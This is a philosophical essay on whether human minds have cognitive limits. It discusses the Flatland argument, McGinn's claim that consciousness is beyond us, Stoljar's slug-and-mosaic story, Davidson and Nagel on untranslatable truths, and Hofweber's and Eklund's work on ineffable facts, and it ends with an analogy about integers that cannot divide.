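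People proved more than two thousand years ago that there is no largest prime. If there were one, we could multiply all the primes together and add 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes would leave a remainder of 1, so the result would have a prime factor that was not among them. This contradicts the assumption that we had multiplied all the primes.

Dennett's point is a good reply to anyone who argues that, because dogs cannot do arithmetic, we can never answer some question that we understand. Dogs are not an example of a mind that understands a question but is closed to the answer. The rat in the maze comes close to being one, because it wants to get to the food and, in its own way, faces the question of which way to turn, but lacks the concept that would give it the answer. We could be in the same position about something we have already noticed, like a child who asks why the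 sky is blue without a concept of wavelength.

The larger difficulty is that the Flatland argument is mainly about things we have never thought to ask about. Chomsky expects our minds to limit the questions we can formulate as well as the answers. The same structure that lets us ask so many questions would keep us from asking others, and a different kind of mind might see that those were the right ones.

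Wolpert takes this further with a single-celled organism, the paramecium. It responds to chemicals in the water, but it cannot understand any question about the world, or even the idea of a question. He asks whether understanding reality might also require something equally basic that we can never imagine. He sees that this is a problem for his own essay, which is a series of questions. Asking questions may be the wrong way to try to understand the world, but he cannot think of another.

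The rat is a more useful comparison than the paramecium, because the rat has a mind and we can point to something it fails to grasp. The paramecium lacks the idea of a question because, as far as anyone knows, it has no ideas at all. Comparing ourselves with it shows that there was once a great step from creatures that do not think to creatures that do, but gives no reason to expect another step of that size above us.

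Boudry grants that there may be unknown unknowns, and that some may remain so because human intelligence is too limited. But he adds that we can say nothing about them, and that it is arrogant to presume that some will always remain unknown. This is a fair criticism of the strong conclusion of the Flatland argument, that there probably are things we cannot conceive. Boudry himself accepts the weak conclusion, that there may be such things.

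### Finite strings of symbols

People who think humans crossed a threshold often point out that language lets us produce infinitely many sentences. Wolpert is more struck by how alike those sentences are. "1 + 1 = 2" is a row of five symbols from a small set. A proof is a finite list of such rows, and every result in mathematics has a proof of this kind. Since physicists state their laws in mathematics, all of physics takes the same form.

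Formal logic shares its structure with human speech, which our ancestors developed to talk around a campfire, among other things. Some writers consider it good fortune that human language has exactly the structure formal logic requires. Wolpert imagines a cynic replying, "Gee, how lucky can you get?" An ant that could describe the world only through scent trails might feel just as lucky that scent trails captured everything it knew about. Wolpert suggests that our mathematics may seem so effective at describing nature because we notice only the parts of nature that it can describe.

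He tries to imagine alternatives, such as proofs that never end, or proofs whose steps are continuous, like the points on a line, instead of coming one at a time. Logicians have studied systems with infinitely long sentences, but he notes that their papers are written in ordinary finite sentences, so they can describe such mathematics but not use it directly.

All our theories have the same form, but this does not show that they can have only a small subject matter. Finite sentences can be about infinite things. Pi's digits never end, but one line is enough to define it as the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. Finite strings do have limits. There are more real numbers than finite strings, so in any one language most real numbers have no name of their own. But mathematicians proved this using finite strings, whereas ants cannot use trails to tell each other that there are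 things trails cannot express.

There is some evidence that finite strings are more than a human habit. In the 1930s, mathematicians who started from very different ideas of calculation arrived at equivalent definitions of it. This suggests that they had found something that does not depend on how people think. Wolpert could reply that these mathematicians were all human and might well have agreed because they shared a limitation.

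Wolpert also admits that his essay is a finite string of symbols, so if such strings cannot capture all of reality, something beyond them may refute his argument. He replies that mathematicians are in much the same position. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, yet mathematicians still trust their theorems. The mere possibility of a hidden contradiction does not justify giving up a proof. This seems right, but by the same standard, the possibility of truths beyond all finite strings, which Wolpert wants us to take seriously, is no reason to believe that there are any.

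### Tools, other people and slower progress

People who argue from animal minds to our own usually compare unaided brains. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, argues that the limits of our biology do not directly imply limits on what we can know, because people think with tools and with one another's help.

Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors find an ape that evolved among medium-sized objects, in weak gravity and at low speeds. They report that it cannot understand curved space or quantum physics, and never will unless its biology changes. Our biology has changed little since then, yet we understand both. The anthropologists were right about our ancestors' brains but could not have foreseen mathematics, writing or scientific institutions. We are no better able to foresee the tools of the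 next 40,000 years.

Metaphors are tools too. Newton explained how a planet can orbit the Sun by comparing it to a cannonball fired from a very high mountain. Ernest Rutherford later explained the atom by comparing electrons to planets. Students learn Rutherford's model, find out where it fails, and move on to a better one. So people can reach an idea that seems to have nothing in common with everyday life by small steps, each of which uses the one before, but rats do not seem to do this.

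Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who says a problem is forever beyond us should have to show that no possible combination of tools would bring us closer to solving it. The argument from simpler minds avoids this demand because it does not claim that any particular problem is beyond us. For the same reason, we cannot learn from it where our limits are or what they would be like.

Wolpert thinks tools may have greatly enlarged the abilities we started with without adding any new kind of ability. A thousand rats with a thousand notebooks would presumably still not discover prime numbers. But a group can understand something that none of its members could, as when brain cells connected in the right way understand prime numbers though no single cell does. Wolpert's own remarks about single cells joining to form animals support this. He expects the organisms or machines that we design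 to conceive of more than we can, probably within 50 to 100 years, and suggests that we ask them what we were missing.

Boudry and colleagues expect science to slow down rather than stop, and compare its limits to a swamp rather than a wall. The prime-number maze can illustrate both kinds of limit. A creature with no concept of a prime could still learn whether a fork's number is divisible by 2, by 3 and so on. Its rule would be to turn left at any multiple of a number it checks, except that number itself, and right everywhere else.

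| What the creature checks | Correct turns out of 97 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it always turns left) | 72 |
| Division by 2 and 3 | 87 |
| Division by 2, 3 and 5 | 93 |
| Division by 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 96 |

The swamp is that each further check takes about as much effort as the last but corrects fewer mistakes. The last mistake is at the first fork, since 1 is not a prime, and the creature could memorize that exception. Its rule would then be right at every fork in the maze. If the maze continued, the rule would first fail at fork 121, which is 11 times 11. Until then, the creature would have no reason to suspect that it was missing anything, even though it had never had the idea of a prime.

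## The claim that we cannot understand consciousness

The comparison with squirrels and rats leaves open what, if anything, is beyond human minds. Some philosophers think one example is how the brain produces conscious experience. John Tyndall, the physicist who may have told Abbott about Helmholtz's flat creatures, called the step from the physics of the brain to the facts of consciousness "unthinkable". He wrote that even if a certain thought always occurred with a certain molecular event in the brain, "we do not possess the intellectual organ" to reason from one to the other. McGinn (1993) quotes Tyndall with approval in *Problems in Philosophy*. He had already argued for much the same conclusion in the 1989 paper that defines cognitive closure.

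### The argument of 1989

Conscious experiences include feeling a pain and seeing a flash of yellow. They depend on the brain, but a brain consists of cells that individually feel nothing, and so does a kidney. McGinn asks what makes the difference. He argues that there is an answer and that human beings can never find it:

1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how the brain produces consciousness.
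2. We cannot form a concept of P by introspection, which is attending to our own experiences.
3. We cannot form one by perceiving the brain.
4. We cannot form one by inference from what we perceive in the brain.
5. We have no other way to form one.
6. So human minds are closed to P.

He thinks P exists because the alternative would be a miracle. Brain states cause conscious states, and he thinks a cause must bring about its effect in some way that would make sense to a mind that knew enough. He compares consciousness with life, which arose from lifeless matter and must have done so through some natural process, whether or not we can discover it. A philosopher could reply that the link between brain and consciousness is a basic law with no further explanation, in which case there would be nothing for our minds to be closed to.

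By introspection we can learn what a pain is like, but not how it depends on the brain, or even that we have a brain. McGinn later suggested that introspection is so limited because we have only one way of detecting a pain, whereas we can learn about a chair by walking around it, looking at it from various distances and touching it. He compared our position to trying to learn all about a chair with our eyes fixed two inches from one of its arms.

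McGinn also argues that we could never have a theory of consciousness that covered every creature. Such a theory would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences. He thinks we could not understand that explanation without a concept of those experiences, and he agrees with Nagel that we cannot form one. This argument applies only to a fully general theory, so we might still be able to explain human consciousness.

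McGinn argues that perceiving the brain does not help either. A surgeon who looks into a living brain sees its shape, color and texture, but not what the patient is experiencing. McGinn asks readers to imagine seeing something in a brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. It would be like seeing something in a rock that made it obvious why the rock was conscious. He thinks they will fail because our senses show us things arranged in space, and no such arrangement seems able to explain an experience.

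Scientists have concepts of many things that they cannot perceive, so the argument also has to exclude inference. McGinn gives two reasons why inference will not lead us to P. The first is that we form theoretical concepts by extending what we observe. For example, we get the concept of a molecule by thinking of something like an ordinary object but much smaller. If we extend what we observe in the brain, we get only more things in space. The second is that scientists introduce a new property only when they need it to explain their data. McGinn holds that every physical event in the brain has a purely physical explanation, so scientists explaining those events would never need to mention consciousness or the property that explains it.

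These reasons apply to someone whose only data come from looking at brains. But researchers can also ask people what they are experiencing while recording their brain activity. They then have to explain why the reports and the recordings go together, and P is by definition what explains this. McGinn considers introspection and perception separately and does not say why we could not infer P from the two combined.

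Reid's Idomenians, imaginary beings who have only sight, could make an inference of this kind. Their reformer could assign each body a number *r* that connects two things they observe, which bodies hide others and how bodies change in size. He would not have arrived at *r* by imagining a smaller version of something he saw. McGinn could answer that nobody has any idea what would do for consciousness what *r* does for depth. That is true of research so far, but it doesn't show that nobody could ever find out.

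The claim that we have no other way to form the concept of P is also doubtful because McGinn concedes that our mathematical concepts do not seem to depend on either perception or introspection. He suggests that a mind that thought about brains and experiences the way we think about numbers might solve the problem easily, though he takes such a mind to be very different from ours. But physicists already use mathematical concepts to describe things that nobody can perceive or picture, so the difference may be one of degree.

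McGinn thinks that if the argument succeeds, P would be an ordinary property, and the way the brain produces consciousness would be no more remarkable than the way the liver produces bile. It seems eerie to us only because we cannot form the right concepts. The explanation might even be simple, since consciousness evolved long before language, which we understand better. McGinn answers the question in his paper's title, *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, with "No and Yes", because he thinks we cannot solve the problem but can stop being troubled by it.

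On this view, step 2 of the Flatland argument is true of us because we cannot form any idea of P. McGinn can refer to P, but only as whatever explains consciousness. Step 3 is false of us because we can tell that something is missing.

### Understanding things as combinations of parts

McGinn's 1993 book extends his view of consciousness to other philosophical problems, including free will, the self and knowledge, though he asks readers only to take the idea seriously. To illustrate such a limit on understanding, he imagines intelligent beings who know that there are gaps between objects but cannot conceive of gaps inside them. They therefore cannot understand how anyone can cut an object in two or squeeze it into a smaller space. McGinn supposes that the explanation is that objects consist of atoms with space between them. We can see that their question belongs to elementary science, but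 to them it would seem a deep philosophical puzzle.

McGinn expects people who cannot reach the correct theory of something to keep returning to the same few answers. About consciousness, he says, philosophers have four favorite responses, which he abbreviates as DIME. They domesticate it, for example by saying that a pain is just a brain state. They declare it irreducible, a basic fact with no explanation. They treat it as magical, the work of a soul or of God. Or they eliminate it, by denying that it exists. McGinn finds all four unsatisfying, and thinks philosophers keep returning to them because the correct theory is out of reach.

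The book also proposes a general account of what we can understand, which McGinn calls the CALM conjecture, for "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings". On this account, we understand a thing when we can see how it results from simpler parts that combine according to rules, as sentences result from words, geometrical figures from points and lines, and liquids from molecules. A pain does not seem to result from nerve cells in this way, however we imagine the cells arranged.

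McGinn (1994), in *The Problem of Philosophy*, speculates that this habit of mind comes from language and vision. Chomsky had suggested that our ability with numbers derives from language, in which we build unlimited sentences from separate words. McGinn adds the sense of space that comes with vision. Together they would give us a mind well suited to thinking about bodies made of smaller bodies, and hence to physics, but poorly suited to anything that does not resemble speech or the visible world.

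The CALM conjecture may explain why some things baffle us, but it does not show that we cannot have theories of them. In a note to the 1993 book, McGinn says that quantum physics is puzzling because it does not fit the CALM pattern, and that Newton may have found gravity puzzling for a similar reason. Yet physicists have extremely successful theories of both. In another note he distinguishes puzzles, for which we have a theory with baffling elements, from mysteries, for which we cannot even formulate one, and he counts consciousness as a mystery. But neither quantum physics nor consciousness fits the pattern, so the conjecture gives no reason to count one as a puzzle and the other as a mystery.

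### Flatlanders of a sort

McGinn's view comes closest to Abbott's story in *Consciousness and Space* (1995). When someone sees a yellow flash, the accompanying brain activity may occur an inch from the back of the head, and it has a shape and size. The experience itself does not seem to have either, and it sounds absurd to ask how many millimeters wide it is. McGinn thinks we locate thoughts in people's heads only because the brain causes them, and he calls this a "courtesy location". He then asks how matter in space could produce something that is not in space, which he calls the space problem.

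McGinn answers that space must be very different from what we take it to be. Scientists have had to revise the ordinary idea of space several times. They stopped thinking of the Earth as its center, accepted a gravitational force that acts across it, and learned that it is curved. Quantum particles have no unique location, which makes it unclear what it means to be in space. McGinn expects consciousness to require the next revision, but he doubts that we can make it.

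McGinn relies on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's argument that we distinguish two things of the same kind by their locations. If so, even a thought as simple as "this is a pebble and so is that" depends on the idea of space. To think of consciousness as it really is, we would have to give up this framework, and then we could not think at all. In a note, McGinn cites *Flatland* and adds that "we too are Flatlanders of a sort", because we tend to treat the space of our experience as the only space there could be.

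The comparison is less discouraging than McGinn suggests. Abbott's Square came to understand three-dimensional space, and people made every revision on McGinn's list, mostly with the help of mathematics. If Strawson is right, we cannot think without some idea of space. But it is less clear why we could not form a different idea of space, which McGinn says the solution requires.

It is also uncertain that experiences lack a location. We cannot tell by introspection where they are, but it does not follow that they are nowhere. Similarly, we can hear someone on the telephone without knowing where they are. Materialists, who hold that experiences are brain processes, can say that a pain has a location that introspection does not reveal. McGinn mentions that they regard the appearance of non-spatiality as an illusion, as science has shown the solidity of objects to be. He says that their position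 is unattractive but does not argue against it in this paper.

### The slugs and the mosaic

The philosopher Daniel Stoljar agrees with McGinn that consciousness puzzles us because of something we do not know. In *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006) he illustrates this with a story, retold in a review on the website Conscious Entities. Slug-like creatures live on a mosaic whose tiles are only triangles and segments of circles. They can detect triangles and whole circles, but not the segments.

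The slugs can work out that squares and hexagons on the mosaic consist of triangles, but they disagree about circles. Some think circles are a second basic element, alongside triangles. Others think circles must somehow consist of triangles too, and a more radical group thinks there are no circles, only an illusion of them. These views correspond to dualism and two kinds of materialism about consciousness.

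The slugs who believe in two elements have a good argument that circles do not consist of triangles. Six triangles that form a hexagon cover about 83 percent of the circle drawn around it, and 96 thinner ones cover 99.9 percent, but no finite number of straight-sided triangles makes a circle. The slugs go wrong only when they infer that circles do not consist of anything else, which assumes that triangles are the only other tiles. The review of *Ignorance and Imagination* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes them as ending up with incompatible beliefs, that the facts about circles depend entirely on other facts and that they do not.

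Stoljar thinks that we are in the same position. He sets out three statements, each of which seems plausible:

- There are truths about experience.
- If there are, every one of them follows from truths that are not about experience.
- If there are, not every one of them does.

These claims cannot all be true. Anyone who thinks everything is ultimately physical has to accept that truths about experience follow from truths that are not about experience. The main reasons to deny this are thought experiments such as Jackson's story of Mary in her black-and-white room. Stoljar replies that these thought experiments draw on the facts we happen to know. A slug that knew everything about triangles but had never met a circle would learn something when it met one. But it also hadn't known about the segments that make up circles, and a slug that knew about all the tiles might have worked out what a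 circle was. In *Slugs and Tiles*, Alter, Howell and Kind treat the slug story as a reply both to Mary's case and to the argument that we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person with no consciousness.

Unlike McGinn's beings who cannot think of gaps, the slugs have the concepts they need to think of a segment, even though none can detect one. They have the concepts of a circle and of a shape made of smaller shapes. A slug might break up a circle and notice that it vanished without leaving any triangles behind. The slugs' ignorance of this one kind of tile is enough to explain their confusion and their quarrels, without any defect in their minds.

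McGinn infers that we will always be ignorant, but Stoljar infers only that we are ignorant now, because philosophers would get stuck in the same way whether they lacked a crucial fact or could never grasp it. Stoljar also gives examples of philosophers who mistook a lack of facts for an impossibility. Descartes, for instance, found it inconceivable that a machine could give sensible answers to questions. On Stoljar's reading, this was because Descartes did not know what physical mechanisms can do, though the reviewer at Conscious Entities is not sure that he was reasoning in this way.

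Stoljar does not say what the missing facts are, but he discusses one possibility, which he calls Russellian. Physics describes how things behave and may leave out what they are like in themselves, and these inner natures could explain experience. The reviewer doubts that we could ever learn anything useful about such natures. If the missing facts are of this kind, our ignorance may be as permanent as McGinn thinks, but because no experiment could reveal them rather than because of how we form concepts.

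Critics have also questioned whether the story counts against dualism. The reviewer points out that the slugs who believe in two basic elements are right about the number but wrong about the second element. According to *The role of ignorance in the problem of consciousness*, a critical review of the book, the ignorance Stoljar attributes to us may threaten materialism at least as much as dualism. Either objection could be right even if our ignorance is temporary.

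### Being baffled and lacking a theory

Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn argues for representational closure but gives evidence only of psychological closure. In *Are there “mysteries” that will forever baffle us?*, Boudry (2017) applies their example of quantum theory to consciousness, arguing that scientists might find the true theory of consciousness even if it always baffled us.

"Flatland Arguments" also says that McGinn only ever discusses direct perception and intuitive understanding. This is not quite fair. His 1989 argument is about which concepts we could form, and it deals with inference as well as perception. His distinction between puzzles and mysteries also allows for true theories that remain baffling. He even considers whether we might have P already and still be baffled, because we know the brain through perception and consciousness through introspection. He replies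 that we have no trouble connecting what we see with what we touch, so the use of two faculties should not baffle us. He says that if God gave us P, we would no longer be baffled.

The charge is more damaging to McGinn's argument that we cannot perceive P in the brain. He concludes this because nothing we can imagine seeing there would remove our sense of mystery. This follows only if seeing P would remove that sense, and McGinn has little evidence that it would. Physicists have had the equations of quantum theory for about a century, and many are still baffled by it. Someone might likewise find P in the brain and describe it correctly, but not recognize it as the answer because consciousness seemed as mysterious as before.

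### Ignoring the science and framing the question

In a 1991 review of McGinn's book *The Problem of Consciousness*, Daniel Dennett complained that anyone who sets limits to our powers should at least look at the concepts that new technology has made available. Vlerick and Boudry, who quote the review, add that McGinn discusses the mind and the brain without mentioning neural networks or any scientific research into how the brain works. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, likewise objects that McGinn ignores the disciplines whose limits he wants to draw, and accuses McGinn of naive empiricism.

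McGinn has a reply in a note to the 1989 paper: the more scientists discover about the workings of the brain, the further these seem from consciousness, so more research of the same kind would not help. He means his argument to cover every concept that anyone could derive from observing the brain, including future ones. But it covers them only if scientists always form new concepts by extending what they observe, or introduce them only to explain physical data. These are claims about how science works, and we can test them by looking at the concepts that scientists have actually introduced. So Dennett's complaint applies to the premise on which the argument most depends.

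Vlerick and Boudry, citing a 2003 paper by the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, also object that if common sense is a poor guide to scientific answers, it may be just as poor at framing the problems. Someone who asked how an eternal soul enters and leaves the body would never find a natural explanation, because no such event occurs. McGinn can answer that the existence of consciousness, unlike that of souls, is not a theory, since we know that we feel pain.

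McGinn's own comparison with life suggests how the question of which property of the brain produces consciousness could be badly framed. Biologists explained growth, reproduction, inheritance and the use of energy one by one, and little of the original question about life remained, even though they never found a single property that makes matter alive. If consciousness is similar, nobody will find the property that produces it, because there is no single property to find.

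Kriegel also argues that it is incoherent to suppose that we understand a problem but could never, even in principle, understand what would count as a solution. McGinn's beings who cannot think of gaps seem to be a counterexample, since they know what squeezing is and wonder how it is possible. Kriegel could say that they do not fully understand their question. But then we may not fully understand our own question about consciousness, and McGinn would lose little by agreeing. According to *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, a reply to Kriegel, neither his objection to the argument for closure nor his direct argument against McGinn's view is convincing.

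### How to show that a question is closed to us

To establish that we are closed to the answer to a question, one would have to show that the question is well framed and has a true answer. One would also have to show that the answer requires a concept we lack, so that neither more evidence nor getting used to a strange theory would be enough, and that no human method could ever supply this concept. Vlerick and Boudry say this means ruling out all possible future science as well as the science we have.

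Showing that we cannot understand consciousness would take a theory of how human beings form concepts. Linguists have something similar for language. Their theory of the grammar that children are born ready to learn implies that some possible languages do not fit that grammar. McGinn says his view would ideally rest on such a theory of human reason, but admits he has nothing remotely comparable to offer. His CALM conjecture is a sketch of what one might look like.

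Without such a theory, McGinn relies on signs that a problem may be beyond us: a lack of progress over generations, a feeling of intellectual cramp, the return of the same unsatisfactory answers, and the temptation to dismiss the problem as a confusion. He grants that these are only initial evidence. He compares someone who still expects an answer to a person who believes that we could fly if we flapped our arms in the right way. But people did eventually fly, by building machines. We also know why flapping fails, because we can calculate how much lift a pair of arms produces, and nobody can do a similar calculation for human thought.

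Some problems with these symptoms were eventually solved. Before Darwin, nobody had a good explanation of how complex organisms came about, and McGinn calls creationism an understandable response to this. In 1850, nine years before Darwin published his answer, an observer who applied McGinn's list might well have concluded that the origin of species was beyond human understanding.

Better evidence, which nobody has, could come from a being that understood consciousness. Reid thought that a blind person could find out that other people see by testing what they can do. In the same way, we could ask this being to predict what experience a change to someone's brain would cause, make the change, and ask the person what they experienced. If the being was always right, even about changes that nobody had tried before, we would have good reason to think that it knew something we did not. If it then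 tried to teach us its theory, and able people spent their lives trying to learn it and failed, we would have reason to think that we could not conceive what it knew. Even this would not be conclusive, since a later generation with better mathematics might succeed.

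## Whether there can be facts no human could think

A being that understood consciousness but could never teach it to us would know something that no human could think. Step 5 of the Flatland argument is the claim that reality may contain such facts, or probably does. Some philosophers deny that this claim makes sense. In 1974 Donald Davidson argued that nothing could count as thought or language if we could not translate it into ours. Hofweber makes a careful case for facts beyond human thought, then argues that there are probably none.

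### Davidson on translation

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson criticized the view that people with very different languages or scientific theories think in ways we cannot translate. He noticed that people who hold this view usually explain the foreign way of thinking in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, claimed that the Hopi language embodies a view of the world that does not match ours, and then used English to convey what some Hopi sentences mean.

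Davidson asked what we would have to find in order to conclude that some creature had concepts we could not translate. He assumed that having concepts goes with having a language. Some of the creature's sounds would then have to be sentences, and many of those sentences would have to be true. To say what truth is for a language, Davidson relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a definition of truth to imply a statement like this one for every sentence:

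"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The statement "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white" names a German sentence and then translates it. Davidson thought we have no better grasp of truth than such statements give us, and every one of them relies on a translation. So he concluded that we can make no sense of a foreign scheme of concepts that is "largely true but not translatable".

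Davidson also considered whether we could learn indirectly of a language we cannot translate. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian. A Saturnian might tell us that he was translating Plutonian. Davidson answered that we would then begin to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly.

Davidson also considered the weaker claim that we could not translate part of a foreign language. He replied that we can work out what people mean only if we assume that they agree with us about most things. If a friend calls a passing ketch a "yawl", he may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use the word differently. We decide by looking at what else he says and believes. Davidson thought that when we cannot make sense of someone's words, nothing definite settles whether their concepts or only their beliefs differ from ours.

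Step 5 requires only that there could be truths we cannot think, not that any alien exists. But if we have no notion of truth apart from translation into our own language, we have no notion of a truth that our language could never express.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. They can talk, count and learn a great deal about the world, but they can never understand Maxwell's equations, general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If ordinary adults lived beside them, nobody would deny that these truths exist merely because the others could not express them.

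Now suppose there had never been any adults. Space would still be curved near the Sun. One nine-year-old might suggest that there are truths none of them could ever grasp, and another might reply with Davidson's argument. The first would be right and the second wrong, although nobody in their world could prove it. Nagel thinks we could be in their position, and that Davidson's argument is no better when we apply it to ourselves.

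The example also suggests where Davidson's argument goes wrong. Clocks on navigation satellites run ahead of clocks on the ground by about 38 millionths of a second a day, as relativity predicts. Light travels about 11 kilometers in that time, so navigation would soon fail if engineers did not correct for the difference. The nine-year-olds could see that navigation works when the adults apply their equations and fails when they don't. They would have good evidence that the equations were true without being able to translate them.

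Davidson has a stronger case against a language that we could not translate at all. The nine-year-olds know that the adults are talking because they can follow most of what the adults say about food, weather and clocks. If they could follow none of it, it is hard to see how they could tell that the adults were speaking. But this shows only a limit on what they could recognize. To conclude that no such language could exist, Davidson would also need to assume that anything we could never recognize as a language is not one, and Nagel's example is a reason to doubt assumptions of this kind.

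### Referring to what we cannot conceive

Another objection to step 5 is that anyone who talks about what we cannot conceive of is already conceiving of it. George Berkeley similarly argued that nobody can conceive of a tree that nobody is conceiving of, because whoever tries has the tree in mind.

However, saying that there are people in Peru you have never heard of doesn't mean you have heard of them. The nine-year-olds can likewise talk about "whatever the adults know about clocks". This is a bare description, which refers to something without any knowledge of its nature. They can use it to ask whether the adults are ever wrong, but not to correct a clock. If a bare description were enough for conceiving, we could conceive of everything, since the phrase "whatever we cannot conceive" would cover anything we had missed. So step 5 must mean that there may be features of reality that we could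 refer to only by a bare description.

Theologians have met the same difficulty when they call God ineffable, because this seems to say something about God. Sebastian Gäb considers whether such a statement contradicts itself, and traces some of the main objections to a paper by the philosopher William Alston. Hofweber answers that the difficulty arises for ineffable objects, if these are objects about which nothing can truly be said, because that would itself be a truth about them. An ineffable fact is only a fact that we cannot state, so we can still say other true things about it, including that we cannot state it.

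A case like Berkeley's tree helps show why there is no contradiction. Suppose that nobody ever thinks about a certain pebble on a distant planet. If someone did single out that pebble and think, "Nobody ever thinks about this pebble," the thought would be false. But the thought would be intelligible, and its content is true as things are. So a fact that nobody ever thinks may still be one that someone could think.

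### What could put a fact beyond us

Hofweber proposes a test for whether a fact is beyond us in principle. Suppose a being knows the fact, has mastered our language, and wants to tell us. If it still could not do so, the fact is ineffable for us. The test excludes facts that we miss only because we have never come across the things they concern. If an alien knows of a star beyond the observable universe, it can tell us the star's name, and we can then use the name to talk about the star, just as we talk about Socrates without having met him.

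In *Inexpressible Ignorance* (2015), the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta argues that there can be something we don't know and cannot even express. Suppose that space consists of places that exist whether or not anything occupies them, as Newton believed. Then everything in the universe could have been one meter over in some direction, with all distances between things unchanged. No measurement could tell us which of these possibilities is actual. We can't express what we don't know by asking whether we are here or one meter away, because "here" refers to wherever the speaker is, so we already know that we are here. David Lewis argued that we are similarly ignorant about the basic properties of physics. He thought we know what mass does, but not which property does it.

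If Dasgupta and Lewis are right, we are ignorant of some things without being able to state what they are. But we have the concepts of place, distance and property, unlike a rat, which has no concept of a prime number. We lack a way to pick out one place or property independently of our own position or of what it does. This gives little support to the idea that reality contains features of a kind too strange for us to conceive. For similar reasons, Hofweber sets aside truths that can be expressed only from a particular point of view. If only you can think what you think when you think "I am hungry now", and only at that moment, the reason is not a defect in other people's minds.

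We might also borrow an alien's word for a property, perhaps without understanding it. We could even borrow its names for facts. If it called some fact "Zog", we could say "Zog is true", and our sentence would be true whenever the alien's was. Hofweber thinks this would be too easy a way to show that we can represent everything. So he grants that we can refer to any object, but does not count naming a fact as representing it.

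He thinks the most serious limit would be structural. Many of our sentences say that some object has some property, as "The road is wet" does. But "The road is wet because it rained" uses "because" to join two complete sentences. A mind that could only attribute properties to objects might be able to think that the road was wet and that rain had fallen, but not that one explained the other. Other facts might require a way of combining ideas that no human mind has. An alien could give us a word for it, but we could no more use that word than the limited mind could use "because".

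### Eklund's alien languages

Matti Eklund's book *Alien Structure* (2024) explores whether there could be facts no human could think. Mahant's review of the book, also titled *Alien Structure* (2025), retells its opening story. An explorer returns from a distant planet where the inhabitants' science is as good as ours but their language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives. When she teaches them our language, they find it incredible that reality could contain what would make our sentences true. Eklund thinks such languages are possible, because it would be a miracle if the languages we know included every possible kind. He also thinks reality may have a structure that only such a language mirrors.

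Eklund (2024), in *Three Kinds of Alienness*, calls one language alien relative to another if it differs in the structure of what its sentences mean and has resources that the other lacks. Unfamiliar grammar alone does not make a language alien in this sense. Suppose a language has only one kind of word and forms sentences by putting words side by side, as in "αβγ". We can translate this sentence as "α, β and γ stand in a certain relation", so the language may say the same kinds of things as English in a different form.

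Eklund distinguishes describing an alien structure from presenting it. Richardson illustrates this with a single letter, "A", that means the same as "Socrates is wise". Both would be true in the same circumstances, but only the sentence has separate parts for the man and for his wisdom. Eklund thinks that English can describe alien structure, as his own book does, but that only an alien language can present it. He allows that we might learn such a language, so humans might be able to conceive a structure that English cannot present.

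Richardson denies that English has even this limit. Suppose that angels use a word, "flurg", for something alien. We can stipulate that a new English word refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund replies that we would not then represent the thing as the angels do. Richardson answers that we can also stipulate that our word has the same logical form as theirs, or at least the features of that form that matter. If so, we differ from the angels in what we understand. We could know that an angel's sentence has a certain meaning, but we might not be able to think the thought it expresses.

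Richardson's stipulations are bare descriptions, so they show how little it takes for a language to represent something. He accepts that ineffable facts may exist, because people can give a public word a meaning by agreement but may not be able to give themselves a new kind of thought that way. Mahant raises a further problem for Eklund. If sentences as strange as "αβγ" can have ordinary meanings, then sentences that look exactly like English could have alien ones. So we would need a way to tell what a language's sentences mean to find out whether it was alien, which was Davidson's original concern.

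### Why we never seem to meet ineffable facts

So step 5 seems to make sense, but this gives no reason to think it is true. Besides comparing us with simpler minds, Hofweber argues that what is the case and what humans can think are very different things, so it would be surprising if they matched exactly. OUPblog's *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis* illustrates this with brain size. Our brains are larger than a squirrel's but much smaller than a truck, and it would be lucky if they were just large enough to represent everything.

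If there are many facts we cannot represent, it is puzzling that we never seem to run into one. We might expect to open a door and see something that none of our concepts fit, or to find that some area of science kept leading to answers nobody could formulate. Hofweber imagines a creature that can think only of things whose English names begin with the letter *b*. Unlike us, it would constantly notice its limits, because it could think about a bird on a branch but would have no concept for the cat watching the bird.

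One possible explanation for why we don't run into ineffable facts is that we can perceive only what our concepts already cover. Kant held a view of this kind. But we know about many things we do not perceive, and we could still expect to run into ineffable facts when we tried to explain what we do perceive. Hofweber therefore looks for an explanation that covers science as well as perception.

### Integers that cannot divide

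He finds one in arithmetic. Suppose that the integers (the positive and negative whole numbers and zero) could think, and that they had concepts of each other and of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but not of division. They could ask what 7 − 4 is, or 8 × 3, or 8 − 10, and the answer would always be an integer, so they could state the answer to every question they could ask. Mathematicians say that a set of numbers is closed under an operation if applying it to members of the set always gives a member of the set.

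The integers would naturally conclude that there was nothing else. But suppose that their world really contains all the fractions as well. Between 0 and 1 alone there are infinitely many, such as ½, ⅓ and 5/8. The integers never meet any of these, because no sum, difference or product of integers leads outside the integers. Whether thinkers in this position notice a gap depends on both the numbers and the operations they have:

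| Numbers they can think of | Operations they can think of | A question they can ask but not answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, … | Addition, multiplication | None |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, … | Addition, multiplication, subtraction | 4 − 7 |
| All the integers | Addition, multiplication, subtraction | None |
| All the integers | Addition, multiplication, subtraction, division | 1 ÷ 2 |
| All the fractions, including the integers | All four, but never dividing by 0 | None |

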